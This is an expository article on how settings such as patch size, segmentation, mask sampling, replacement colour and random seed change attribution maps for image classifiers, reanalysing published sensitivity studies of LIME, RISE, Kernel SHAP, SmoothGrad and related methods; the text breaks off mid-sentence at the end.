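# Why attribution maps depend on perturbation type, segmentation, mask sampling and sparsity settings

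## How attribution maps are made and where settings enter

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of an input, usually a photograph, for its contribution to a model's output. People use these maps to find out what an image classifier relies on. For example, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used one to work out why a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and found that the network had identified the one black sheep as a cow. The methods that produce these maps have their own settings, here called hyperparameters, which someone has to choose and which are unrelated to how the classifier was trained.

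Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, showed that those choices can change the explanation of a single prediction. They took a photograph that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, labels "match stick" with a probability of 0.535. They explained the label with four methods and made three maps with each, changing one hyperparameter at a time. All twelve maps were different. LIME's maps changed with the random seed. With sliding-patch occlusion, the red area marking the fire as evidence grew with the patch size. Meaningful Perturbation gave more scattered maps as the blur radius increased, and SmoothGrad gave smoother ones as the number of samples increased. The differences came from the settings, since the network, photograph and prediction stayed the same. One image cannot show how common such differences are, but the next section gives averages.

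Some notation makes this precise. Let $f$ be a classifier that takes an image $x$ and returns the probability of one class. Bansal and colleagues write an attribution method as a function

$$a = A(f, x, \mathcal{H}),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hyperparameters and $a$ is the map, with a number between −1 and 1 for each pixel. Negative numbers mark evidence against the class. For some methods $\mathcal{H}$ can be empty, according to the supplement to *SAM*. For all others, a map published without its $\mathcal{H}$ lacks one of its three inputs, and nobody can reproduce it from the model and the image alone.

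### The perturbation pipeline

Many attribution methods hide parts of the input and record how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods and described each by three choices: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the feature's influence. They built more than 60 new methods by recombining these choices. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) divides the process for images into five steps.

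1. Segment the image into $S$ regions, each of which the method hides or shows as a whole. Most of the information in an image lies in the relations between many pixels, so hiding a single pixel rarely moves the output. The regions can be the squares of a grid or superpixels, which follow colour and position.
2. Sample masks. A mask $z$ is a row of $S$ ones and zeros, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "hide". A 7 × 7 grid already allows $2^{49}$ masks, about 560 trillion, so a method can only ever try a few of them.
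3. Replace the hidden regions with something else. If $m$ is the mask spread out over the pixels and $r$ is the replacement, the altered image is $\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot r$, where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The replacement may be flat grey, a blurred copy of the image, noise, or content that another model paints in. (The supplement to *SAM* uses 1 for a replaced pixel, which turns the formula round.)
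4. Query the model: run $f$ on every altered image and record the output.
5. Compute a score for each segment or pixel from the pairs of masks and outputs.

The classifier takes part only in step 4. The rest is up to whoever makes the map.

Names such as LIME or RISE usually refer to a whole pipeline, with particular choices at every step. Pihlgren and Främling use them only for the formula in step 5 and swap the other steps freely. When they hid segments one at a time, on three networks from 2012 to 2015, all five scoring formulas produced the same ranking of segments. The pipeline is still in use on newer problems. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) likewise describes LIME as segmentation, perturbation and a fitted model, and applies it to classifiers of document images.

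### Five perturbation methods

Sliding-patch occlusion is the simplest method. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left the dog's ball in view, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". The score at position $i$ is the drop in probability, $f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_i)$. The method isn't random, but the user must choose the patch's size, colour and stride, the number of pixels it moves each time. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3 gives 66 × 66 positions, so the map takes 4,356 queries. People often choose the patch size by how the map looks. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six patches from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 and chooses 35 × 35 as a good trade-off between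 sharp results and a smooth appearance.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random sets of superpixels and fits a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the classifier, to the outputs. The surrogate $g$ is linear, with one weight per superpixel, and minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,\tilde{x}_z)^2/\sigma^2\right).$$

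The kernel $\pi_x$ gives altered images less influence the further they are from the original, as measured by a distance $D$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly that influence fades. The term $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ non-zero weights; Ribeiro and colleagues used $K = 10$ for their image example. Each pixel then gets its superpixel's weight as its score. LIME segments images with the Quickshift algorithm by default, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), but Bansal and colleagues ran it with SLIC. Two papers that both report "LIME" may therefore have segmented images differently.

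RISE does without a surrogate. Petsiuk and colleagues take the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ to be the average output over all random masks $M$ that leave it visible, and estimate it from $N$ of them:

$$a(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda)=1\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

RISE makes each mask from a 7 × 7 grid of cells. It keeps each cell with probability 0.5, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random number of pixels. The soft edges and shifts let neighbouring pixels receive different scores, whereas standard LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. The 2018 experiments used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50, numbers the paper describes as chosen empirically.

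Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression and changes the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted the fitted weights to equal Shapley values, a notion from game theory: add the segments to an empty image one after another, note how much the output changes when a given segment arrives, and average over all possible orders. They proved that a regression without the penalty $\Omega$ yields these values if a mask that keeps $|z|$ of the $S$ segments has the weight

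$$\pi(z) = \frac{S-1}{\binom{S}{|z|}\,|z|\,(S-|z|)}.$$

With 49 segments, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of about 0.02 to a mask that keeps or hides exactly one segment, and about $10^{-15}$ to a mask that keeps 24. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to masks close to the full image. In principle, Lundberg and Lee handle hidden segments by taking the model's expected output given the visible ones. In practice, they assume that features are independent, and sometimes also that the model is linear. Under both assumptions, average values can replace the hidden segments.

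Even when nothing is random and every possible mask is available, these scores can differ widely because each method correctly measures something slightly different. Suppose an idealised classifier outputs 1 if at least one of a dog's two ears is visible and 0 otherwise. Occluding one ear at a time gives each ear a score of 0, since the other ear suffices. Kernel SHAP gives each ear 0.5. RISE gives each ear 1 and an irrelevant patch of background 0.75, because three quarters of the masks leave at least one ear visible.

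Meaningful Perturbation, introduced in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), fits the pipeline less neatly because it learns a single mask instead of drawing many. Gradient descent adjusts the mask's values, which run continuously from 0 to 1, to sharply lower the class score while hiding as little of the image as possible. Steps 2, 4 and 5 thus merge into a loop, and the learned mask is the attribution map. The many default settings include 300 iterations, a learning rate of 0.1, a 28 × 28 mask enlarged eightfold, a maximum blur of 10 pixels, a sparsity penalty of $10^{-4}$ that keeps the hidden area small, a smoothness penalty of $10^{-2}$ that discourages ragged masks, and a circular starting mask in the centre of the image.

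### Three gradient methods

Gradient methods hide nothing. They ask how the class score $S_c$, the number a network computes for class $c$ before turning it into a probability, responds to tiny changes in each pixel. The plain gradient map is

$$a = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass. Strictly speaking, the method has no settings, so $\mathcal{H}$ is empty, but displaying the map still involves choices. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient's largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. *SmoothGrad*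 (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also capped extreme values at the 99th percentile, because a few very bright pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that the gradient may swing sharply between two images that a person cannot tell apart. SmoothGrad therefore averages it over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

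In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad maps for the image network Inception v3 by eye. They preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Bansal and colleagues later found pixel-level differences beyond 50 samples that are easy to miss by eye.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference image meant to contain no signal, to the real one:

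$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral to within 5 per cent. Users can check the approximation by confirming that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and if they do not, more steps are needed. This check cannot help users choose a baseline, because the exact integral passes it for any baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image, but acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also signify the absence of objects.

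### Three kinds of setting

Some settings affect only how precisely an attribution map is estimated, and they would stop mattering with unlimited computing time. Two LIME runs with different seeds would converge on the same map if each could draw masks forever, and two SmoothGrad runs would also converge. Other settings change what the map measures. With a larger patch, for example, occlusion measures the loss of a larger region, however long it runs. As Fong and Vedaldi write, what an explanation means depends largely on what it means to vary the input.

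The remaining settings control how a method searches for its answer (optimisation) or which answers it favours (regularisation). Running the search longer does not reliably remove their effect. A penalty still applies however long the search runs, and more iterations may not lead to the best mask, because the result can depend on the starting point.

| Method | Specify the question | Govern estimation | Govern optimisation or regularisation |
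|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | patch size and colour | stride | none |
| LIME | segments, replacement, kernel width σ | number of samples, seed | limit K on non-zero weights |
| RISE | mask grid, probability of keeping a cell, replacement | number of masks, seed | none |
| Kernel SHAP | segments, replacement | number of samples, seed | none |
| Meaningful Perturbation | replacement, blur radius | random shifts of the image | penalties, iterations, learning rate, starting mask |
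| Plain gradient | none | none | none |
| SmoothGrad | noise level σ | number of samples, seed | none |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline | number of steps | none |

*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that SmoothGrad's noise level determines the limit to which the average converges, while the number of samples only determines how close a given map gets to that limit. The same distinction applies to the match-stick maps. More computation would have narrowed the differences in the LIME and SmoothGrad rows, which varied the estimation, but not those in the patch and blur-radius rows, which changed what was being estimated.

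Some settings belong in more than one column. The number of segments defines the question, but it also affects estimation, because a finer division allows more masks and so needs more samples. Petsiuk and colleagues give this as one reason for their coarse grid. LIME's kernel width sets how local the explanation should be, but a narrow kernel leaves only a few samples with any real weight, which makes the fit noisier. The kernel's shape can also change the explanation itself. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee found that replacing LIME's kernel with the Shapley one significantly changed how non-linear effects were divided among the features. The sparsity penalty in Meaningful Perturbation guides the search, but it also determines how small a region has to be to count as an answer. The random seed belongs in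 different columns for different methods. In LIME it determines the sample of masks, whereas in Meaningful Perturbation it determines where the search begins if the user starts from a random mask instead of the default circle.

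## How sensitivity is measured, and how large it is

Sensitivity here means how much a map, or its quality score, changes when someone alters a hyperparameter and leaves the model and the input alone. Much of this literature uses the word differently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which compares mathematical definitions, uses it for how much an explanation changes when the input changes. That definition doesn't cover the match-stick example, where the input never changed. Researchers measure sensitivity to hyperparameters either by comparing the maps with one another or by scoring each map for quality and measuring the spread of the scores. The two approaches can give different answers about which settings matter.

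### Comparing two maps

Bansal and colleagues took their three similarity measures from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The simplest is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ pixels of each map from lowest to highest score, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$. If there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation between two maps is 1 if they rank the pixels identically, −1 if the rankings are reversed and near 0 if they are unrelated. Only the order counts, so doubling every score in a map doesn't change the correlation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* calculates it twice, once with the scores' signs and once with their absolute values. If a new setting turned all the evidence for a class into equally strong evidence against it, the signed correlation would fall to −1 while the correlation of absolute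 values would stay at 1.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the maps neighbourhood by neighbourhood. For a small window that covers the same place in both maps, with scores $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where the $\mu$ are means, the $\sigma^2$ variances and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and the small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final figure is the average over all windows, and identical maps get 1. Unlike the rank correlation, SSIM falls when a map keeps its pattern but becomes fainter.

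The third measure compares histograms of gradients. It divides each map into cells, records the directions in which the scores rise within each cell, and correlates the two maps' records. In effect, it tests whether the maps have edges in the same places. LIME's maps almost inevitably do, because their scores change only at superpixel borders. Bansal and colleagues found high values when they changed LIME's seed, and they attributed this to the segmentation.

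SSIM has the opposite weakness. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that its expected absolute value is smallest when the two maps are statistically uncorrelated, as random noise is. The paper studies tests that scramble a network's weights, but the result matters here too, because a low SSIM after a change of setting may mean either that the map now highlights a different part of the photograph or merely that both maps are noisy. None of the three measures comes with a threshold below which a person would read the two maps differently.

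### Scoring the quality of a map

Localisation error measures how badly a map locates the main object in a photograph, using outlines people have drawn. It is easy to understand, but Petsiuk and colleagues object that it tests whether the map agrees with people rather than with the network. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a map that correctly highlights the road gets a worse score.

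Deletion and insertion are two scores that evaluate an attribution map without human judgment. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the probability of the class. If the network depends on the highest-ranked pixels, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

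A third score, symmetric relevance gain (SRG), combines the two. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, remove pixels once with the most important first and once with the least important first, and take the area between the curves:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{area}_{\text{least first}} - \text{area}_{\text{most first}}.$$

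Removing the least important pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, provided the replacement is the same. SRG is therefore insertion minus deletion. A random map scores 0 on average because neither order has an advantage, and the theoretical maximum is 1. The subtraction also cancels the general drop in the network's confidence that comes from removing any pixels. When Blücher and colleagues ranked the same explanation methods using 40 ways of removing pixels, they got 17 different rankings by the most-first area, 23 by the least-first area and 7 by SRG.

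A small example shows how these scores relate to map similarity. Suppose an image has four segments, A to D. An idealised classifier's probability is 0.6 if A is visible plus 0.3 if B is visible, and C and D have no effect. Each area in the table is the average probability over the five images from untouched to fully hidden.

| Map's order of importance | Deletion | Insertion | SRG | Spearman with first map |
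|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| A, B, D, C | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.66 | 0.24 | −0.42 | −1 |

Swapping A with B changes the map as much as swapping C with D, as measured by Spearman's correlation. Only the first swap lowers the map's quality, because the classifier doesn't use C or D. A map can therefore change a lot without its score changing. If a map becomes fainter but keeps its order, SSIM falls, but deletion, insertion and SRG stay the same because they depend only on the order.

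These scores have settings of their own, such as the colour of a deleted pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that the scores can be statistically unreliable when applied to individual maps, which is a reason to distrust small differences. A later section discusses this problem.

### What an average over images leaves out

Papers on attribution usually report one mean score for a whole dataset, which can hide how much a setting affects the maps for individual images. Suppose that, on a scale where higher is better, changing a setting lowers the score of one image's map from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises another's from 0.1 to 0.9. The mean stays at 0.5, even though the quality of both maps has changed greatly.

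Let $q_{ij}$ be the score of image $i$ under setting $j$, with $n$ images in all, and let SD be the standard deviation. There are then two ways to summarise the spread:

$$s_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{SD}_j(q_{ij}), \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \text{SD}_j\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_{ij}\Bigr).$$

$s_{\text{image}}$ takes the spread for each image and then averages over images, while $s_{\text{mean}}$ averages over images first and then takes the spread. In the example they are 0.4 and 0. $s_{\text{mean}}$ can never be larger than $s_{\text{image}}$, and the gap between them comes from changes that help some images and harm others. Someone choosing a default for a software package can reasonably use $s_{\text{mean}}$, but a doctor with one scan and one map needs $s_{\text{image}}$.

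Bansal and colleagues calculated both, in different experiments, and readers can easily mix them up.

### Changing one setting at a time

Their 2020 study is the broadest of its kind. They drew 1,735 photographs at random from those in the ImageNet validation set that four classifiers all label correctly. Two were ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and two were "robust" versions of the same designs, trained on images with small alterations meant to cause mistakes. This training reduces accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 labels 56 per cent of the validation images correctly, compared with 76 per cent for the ordinary one. Because the sample contains only correctly labelled photographs, the study provides little evidence about maps for mistaken predictions, which are often the ones people want explained.

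For each method, Bansal and colleagues made a reference map, usually with the default settings. They then changed one hyperparameter and measured how similar the new maps were to the reference. They also scored every map for localisation error, deletion and insertion. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-50, as well as SSIM for the robust version. Figures after "±" are spreads of the first kind, $s_{\text{image}}$.

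| Setting varied | Values | SSIM | SSIM, robust network | Localisation error | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, samples | 50 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| Sliding patch, width | 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Sliding patch, width | 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
| LIME, seed | 5 seeds | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
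| Meaningful Perturbation, seed | 5 seeds | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Changing LIME's seed altered the maps more than a tenfold change in patch width did, as measured by SSIM. But the change in patch width affected the insertion score between three and four times as much as the seed did. One possible reason, suggested by the four-segment example, is that a new seed mostly reshuffles superpixels that the network hardly uses, which alters the map without changing the score much.

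Localisation error varied more than the other scores. Its spread was about half its mean across the ordinary networks and about a third across the robust ones. Changing the patch width by one pixel barely altered the map or the insertion score, but produced a spread of 0.12 in localisation error. Measuring localisation requires applying a cut-off to the map to get a definite region, and a small change near the cut-off can presumably shift that region a lot.

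Sensitivity also depends on the network. Taken together, the three quality scores varied 2.4 times less across the tested settings for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones. This advantage is clear for gradient-based methods but disappears for wide changes in patch size, where the robust ResNet-50's maps were less similar than the ordinary ResNet-50's. For LIME and sliding patches, Bansal and colleagues suggest that the robust networks learned to withstand small changes to pixels but not the loss of whole regions. Any measured sensitivity of LIME or SmoothGrad is therefore specific to the networks tested.

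### How to read the ratio of 130.5

The best-known numbers in the study compare the effects of different hyperparameters. For LIME, changing the number of superpixels moved the insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much as changing the seed, and changing the number of iterations moved it 74 times as much. There are two reasons to be cautious about treating these ratios as a ranking of which hyperparameters matter most.

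The ratios compare values of $s_{\text{mean}}$, the spread between averages taken over all 1,735 images. Most of a seed's effect cancels in such an average, because the same seed raises the result for some images and lowers it for others. If its effects on different images are independent, averaging shrinks the seed's effect by a factor of $\sqrt{1735}$, or about 42. The effect of the superpixel count shrinks much less if it shifts the results for most images in the same direction.

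A rough correction is to divide the published ratios by 42, which gives about 3.1 for LIME's superpixels, 0.4 for the blur radius and 1.8 for the iterations. These are lower bounds on the ratio for a typical single image, because the effects of these settings may also have partly cancelled in the averaging. The ratios would also be higher if the random variation from the seed were partly shared between images. So the number of superpixels does seem to matter more than the seed even for one map, but the evidence supports a ratio of at least 3, not 130. The published ratio for the blur radius does not settle whether the radius or the seed matters more to a person looking at one map.

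The ratios also depend on the values that Bansal and colleagues chose to compare. For Meaningful Perturbation they tried 10, 150, 300 and 450 iterations. Ten is a thirtieth of the default, and on an ordinary network the search has barely begun by then, so without that value the ratio would probably have been well below 74. The blur radius ran from half to three times the default. For LIME, *SAM* mentions 50 and 150 superpixels but doesn't give the full range behind the 130.5. Seeds have no range, because seed 4 is no further from seed 0 than seed 1 is.

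The table's two rows for patch width show how much this matters, since they cover the same setting of the same method. The difference between the smallest and largest patch is 2 pixels in the narrow sweep and 48 in the wide one, which is 24 times as large, while the spread in insertion scores is 6.6 times as large. Either spread could be reported as the sensitivity to patch width, and dividing each by the size of its range would not make them agree, because the effect is not proportional to the range. The wide sweep at least has a basis outside the experiment, because Bansal and colleagues chose it to cover sizes that other papers had used. A ratio between the sensitivities to two settings is most meaningful when both ranges have that kind of basis.

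### Changing settings in combination

In 2024, Pihlgren and Främling instead tested combinations of choices across the steps of the pipeline. They divided and masked the image in three ways, all with soft edges. Two used versions of a 7 × 7 grid, and one used 49 SLIC superpixels. They combined these with four ways of sampling masks, up to three sample sizes, three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and five formulas for turning outputs into scores, which gave over 300 pipelines. They ran each pipeline on 1,000 images, one for every ImageNet class, and measured the results by SRG. This took nearly a billion calls to the networks.

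Researchers have compared per-segment scoring, as in LIME, with per-pixel scoring adapted from RISE. The per-pixel method gives a pixel near a segment border a weighted average of the scores of the segments around it.

The table below shows average SRG, in per cent, for the four formulas tested with every kind of sampling. Prediction Difference Analysis (PDA) scores a segment by how far the output falls on average when the segment is hidden. "Extremes first" sampling resembles the usual procedure of Kernel SHAP. It starts with masks that hide nothing or everything, then uses those that hide or keep a single segment, then two segments, and so on until the budget runs out.

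| Masks | Number | LIME | Kernel SHAP | RISE | PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment hidden | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One segment visible | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Extremes first | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Extremes first | 400 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
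| Extremes first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 14.7 |

The formulas give similar results in most rows, and the differences between rows are larger. All four formulas fall between 24.0 and 25.8 with thousands of random masks, but none gets above 18.8 with the same number of masks chosen extremes first. Even Kernel SHAP does better with random masks than with the kind it normally uses.

Segmentation had a smaller but consistent effect. With per-segment scoring and the same smoothing, moving from the grid to SLIC raised the average SRG by 2.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the formula, while the formulas differed by about 1 point. Per-pixel scoring added 1.4 to 2.1 points on the grids but only 0.5 to 0.8 on SLIC superpixels, no more than the difference between formulas. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation, sampling and per-pixel scoring matter more than the formula. Their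 results support this for segmentation and sampling, but for per-pixel scoring only on grids.

This complicates many published comparisons. Testing LIME against RISE with each method's original implementation also compares superpixels with a grid and flat scores with smooth ones. One method may do better because of these differences rather than its formula.

### Where the formula did matter

The row for 50 random masks breaks the pattern, with RISE scoring 16.0 and LIME 6.8, the lowest value in the table. Pihlgren and Främling implemented LIME as a plain least-squares fit with one weight per segment, for up to 49 segments, plus a constant. The 50 masks therefore had to determine up to 50 unknowns.

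With as many equations as unknowns, a linear model can usually match every output exactly, but because the network is not linear, the weights then have to absorb all of its non-linear behaviour. If $Z$ is the 50 × 50 table of masks, including a column of ones for the constant, and $y$ is the list of outputs, the weights are $Z^{-1}y$. When $Z$ is random, some of its rows are close to combinations of others, so inverting it magnifies small irregularities in $y$ into large errors. RISE avoids the inversion by averaging the roughly 25 outputs in which a segment was visible, which gives a crude but fairly stable estimate.

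The rest of the table is consistent with this explanation. Kernel SHAP also scored 6.8. It differs from this version of LIME only in giving some masks more weight, which makes no difference to a fit that passes through every point. With 400 masks there are eight equations for each unknown, and LIME overtakes RISE.

Fifty masks can be enough for LIME, however. When each mask hid one segment, the fit again had about 50 equations for about 50 unknowns, yet LIME scored 13.3 like all the others. Each of those equations differs from the one for the untouched image by a single unknown, so a segment's weight is just the drop in output when that segment is hidden, and no error builds up. LIME failed when a small number of masks was combined with random sampling and an unrestricted fit. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to allow only a limited number of non-zero weights, a restriction that would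 probably have made the failure less severe.

That one cell also distorts the overall averages. Over all rows, RISE leads LIME by about 17.3 to 16.5, but without the row for 50 random masks, LIME leads by 17.9 to 17.5. The formulas' average ranking therefore depends on whether the experiment includes a configuration that few people would choose.

A second, less conspicuous exception is that PDA scored 9.0 and Kernel SHAP 17.3 with 400 masks chosen extremes first. The 400 masks include only some of the 1,176 that hide two segments and the 1,176 that keep two, so some segments may appear in these masks far more often than others. PDA takes simple averages and cannot correct for this imbalance, whereas a regression accounts for what else was hidden in each mask. This explanation is a guess, but the gap of 8 points is nearly as large as the one between RISE and LIME.

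### What each kind of sweep misses

With five settings and four values each, changing one setting at a time takes 16 configurations, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Having fewer configurations leaves room for more images and for comparing the maps one by one, as Bansal and colleagues did. But the result applies only near the starting configuration. For example, replacing LIME's formula with that of RISE changes SRG by −0.2 points when there are thousands of random masks and by +9.2 points when there are 50. Both measurements are correct, but the first could lead someone to conclude that the formula is unimportant, and the second that no setting matters more.

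A combined sweep can reveal such interactions only among the options it includes, and this one included only a few for each step. Pihlgren and Främling always used about 49 segments, hid each segment with probability 0.5 when sampling at random, and replaced hidden regions with the mean colour of the training images. Using only one replacement may be the most serious gap. Blücher and colleagues varied the replacement, the number and shape of the segments, and the network, and measured how much of its original confidence the network keeps when random segments are hidden. Changing the replacement produced a variation of 0.188 in this measure, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape. These figures describe the altered images, not the maps made from them, so they can't be compared directly with the SRG figures. Still, a study that keeps the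 replacement fixed can't show that segmentation matters more than the replacement.

Another limitation of the combined study is its use of averages. LIME's 25.8 and RISE's 25.6 with thousands of masks are means over 1,000 images and many pipelines. The two formulas therefore produce maps of similar average quality, but their maps could still disagree on every photograph. Comparing the maps, as Bansal and colleagues did, could reveal such disagreement, but they did not vary the settings in combination.

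Later work suggests that interactions between hyperparameters are common. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) studies the related problem of tracing a model's output to training examples instead of pixels. It reports that the choice of one hyperparameter can affect how sensitive the quality score is to the others, and that the best configuration changes with the dataset and model.

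The newest measurement for attribution maps comes from *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026), which tested LIME with different combinations of segmentation and sample count. It used a ResNet-50 trained to classify scanned pages, so it adds evidence about LIME but not about newer networks. For each segmentation, the researchers ran LIME repeatedly with different random masks and calculated the average Spearman correlation between runs. They ranked segments, not pixels as Bansal and colleagues did, so large and small segments count equally. The correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift superpixels, 0.79 with SLIC and 0.975 with a 4 × 4 grid. More samples improved agreement, but finer segmentations needed far more of them before the maps stabilized. A test that varied only the random seed would therefore have found LIME badly unstable or almost perfectly repeatable, depending on whether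 it used Quickshift or the coarse grid.

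## Perturbation type: what replaces a hidden region

Pihlgren and Främling filled hidden regions with the same mean colour in every one of their pipelines. A classifier with only two inputs shows how much a different filling can change. Suppose that it is linear, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and that $x_i$ is the brightness of region $i$, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Hiding a region sets its brightness to a replacement value $r_i$, so occlusion gives it the score

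$$a_i = f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_i) = w_i(x_i - r_i).$$

The table gives the scores for the weights $w = (2, 1)$ and the image $x = (0.5, 0.9)$, with the same replacement for both regions.

| Replacement | Score of region 1 | Score of region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 (white) | −1.0 | −0.1 |

When hidden regions are replaced with black, region 1 is rated more important than region 2. The order flips at a replacement shade of $r = 0.1$, which most people would still call black. With mid-grey, region 1 gets zero attribution, even though the classifier gives it twice the weight of region 2, because it is already mid-grey and hiding it changes nothing. With white, both regions count as evidence against the class.

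Every row is correct, because each score is the exact change in output when a region goes from its replacement value $r$ to its real brightness. With a linear classifier, changing the replacement from $r$ to $r'$ shifts the score of region $i$ by $w_i(r_i - r'_i)$. This shift does not depend on the photograph, so averaging over more images will not remove it. The baseline in Integrated Gradients affects its scores in the same way.

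### LIME and a segment's own colour

People who use LIME may not know which replacement they have chosen. The original paper shows greyed-out superpixels, but Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default of the image version as each segment's own mean colour, with a fixed colour as an option. They proved that for a linear classifier with weight $\lambda_u$ on pixel $u$, LIME's score for a segment $J$ converges, as the number of masks grows, to

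$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u (x_u - r_u).$$

This is the occlusion score again, summed over the segment's pixels. It no longer depends on LIME's kernel width, but it still depends on what replaces the hidden region.

If $r_u$ is the mean colour of the segment and the segment is uniform, then $x_u = r_u$ everywhere and the score is zero, however large the weights. For example, replacing the plain red face of a stop sign with its mean colour leaves it unchanged. A textured segment can also score zero. If four pixels have brightness 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0, each with a weight of 0.5, replacing them with black gives the segment a score of 1.6. Replacing them with their mean of 0.8 gives 0, because the weights are equal and deviations from a mean add up to zero. The segment gets a nonzero score only if the classifier weights its bright and dark pixels differently. With this default, LIME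 therefore measures the contribution of variation within a segment, not the contribution of its colour. Superpixel algorithms group pixels of similar colour, so their segments tend to have little variation to measure.

The problem is not confined to linear classifiers. With a very wide kernel, Garreau and Mardaoui showed, the score of segment $j$ for any classifier tends to

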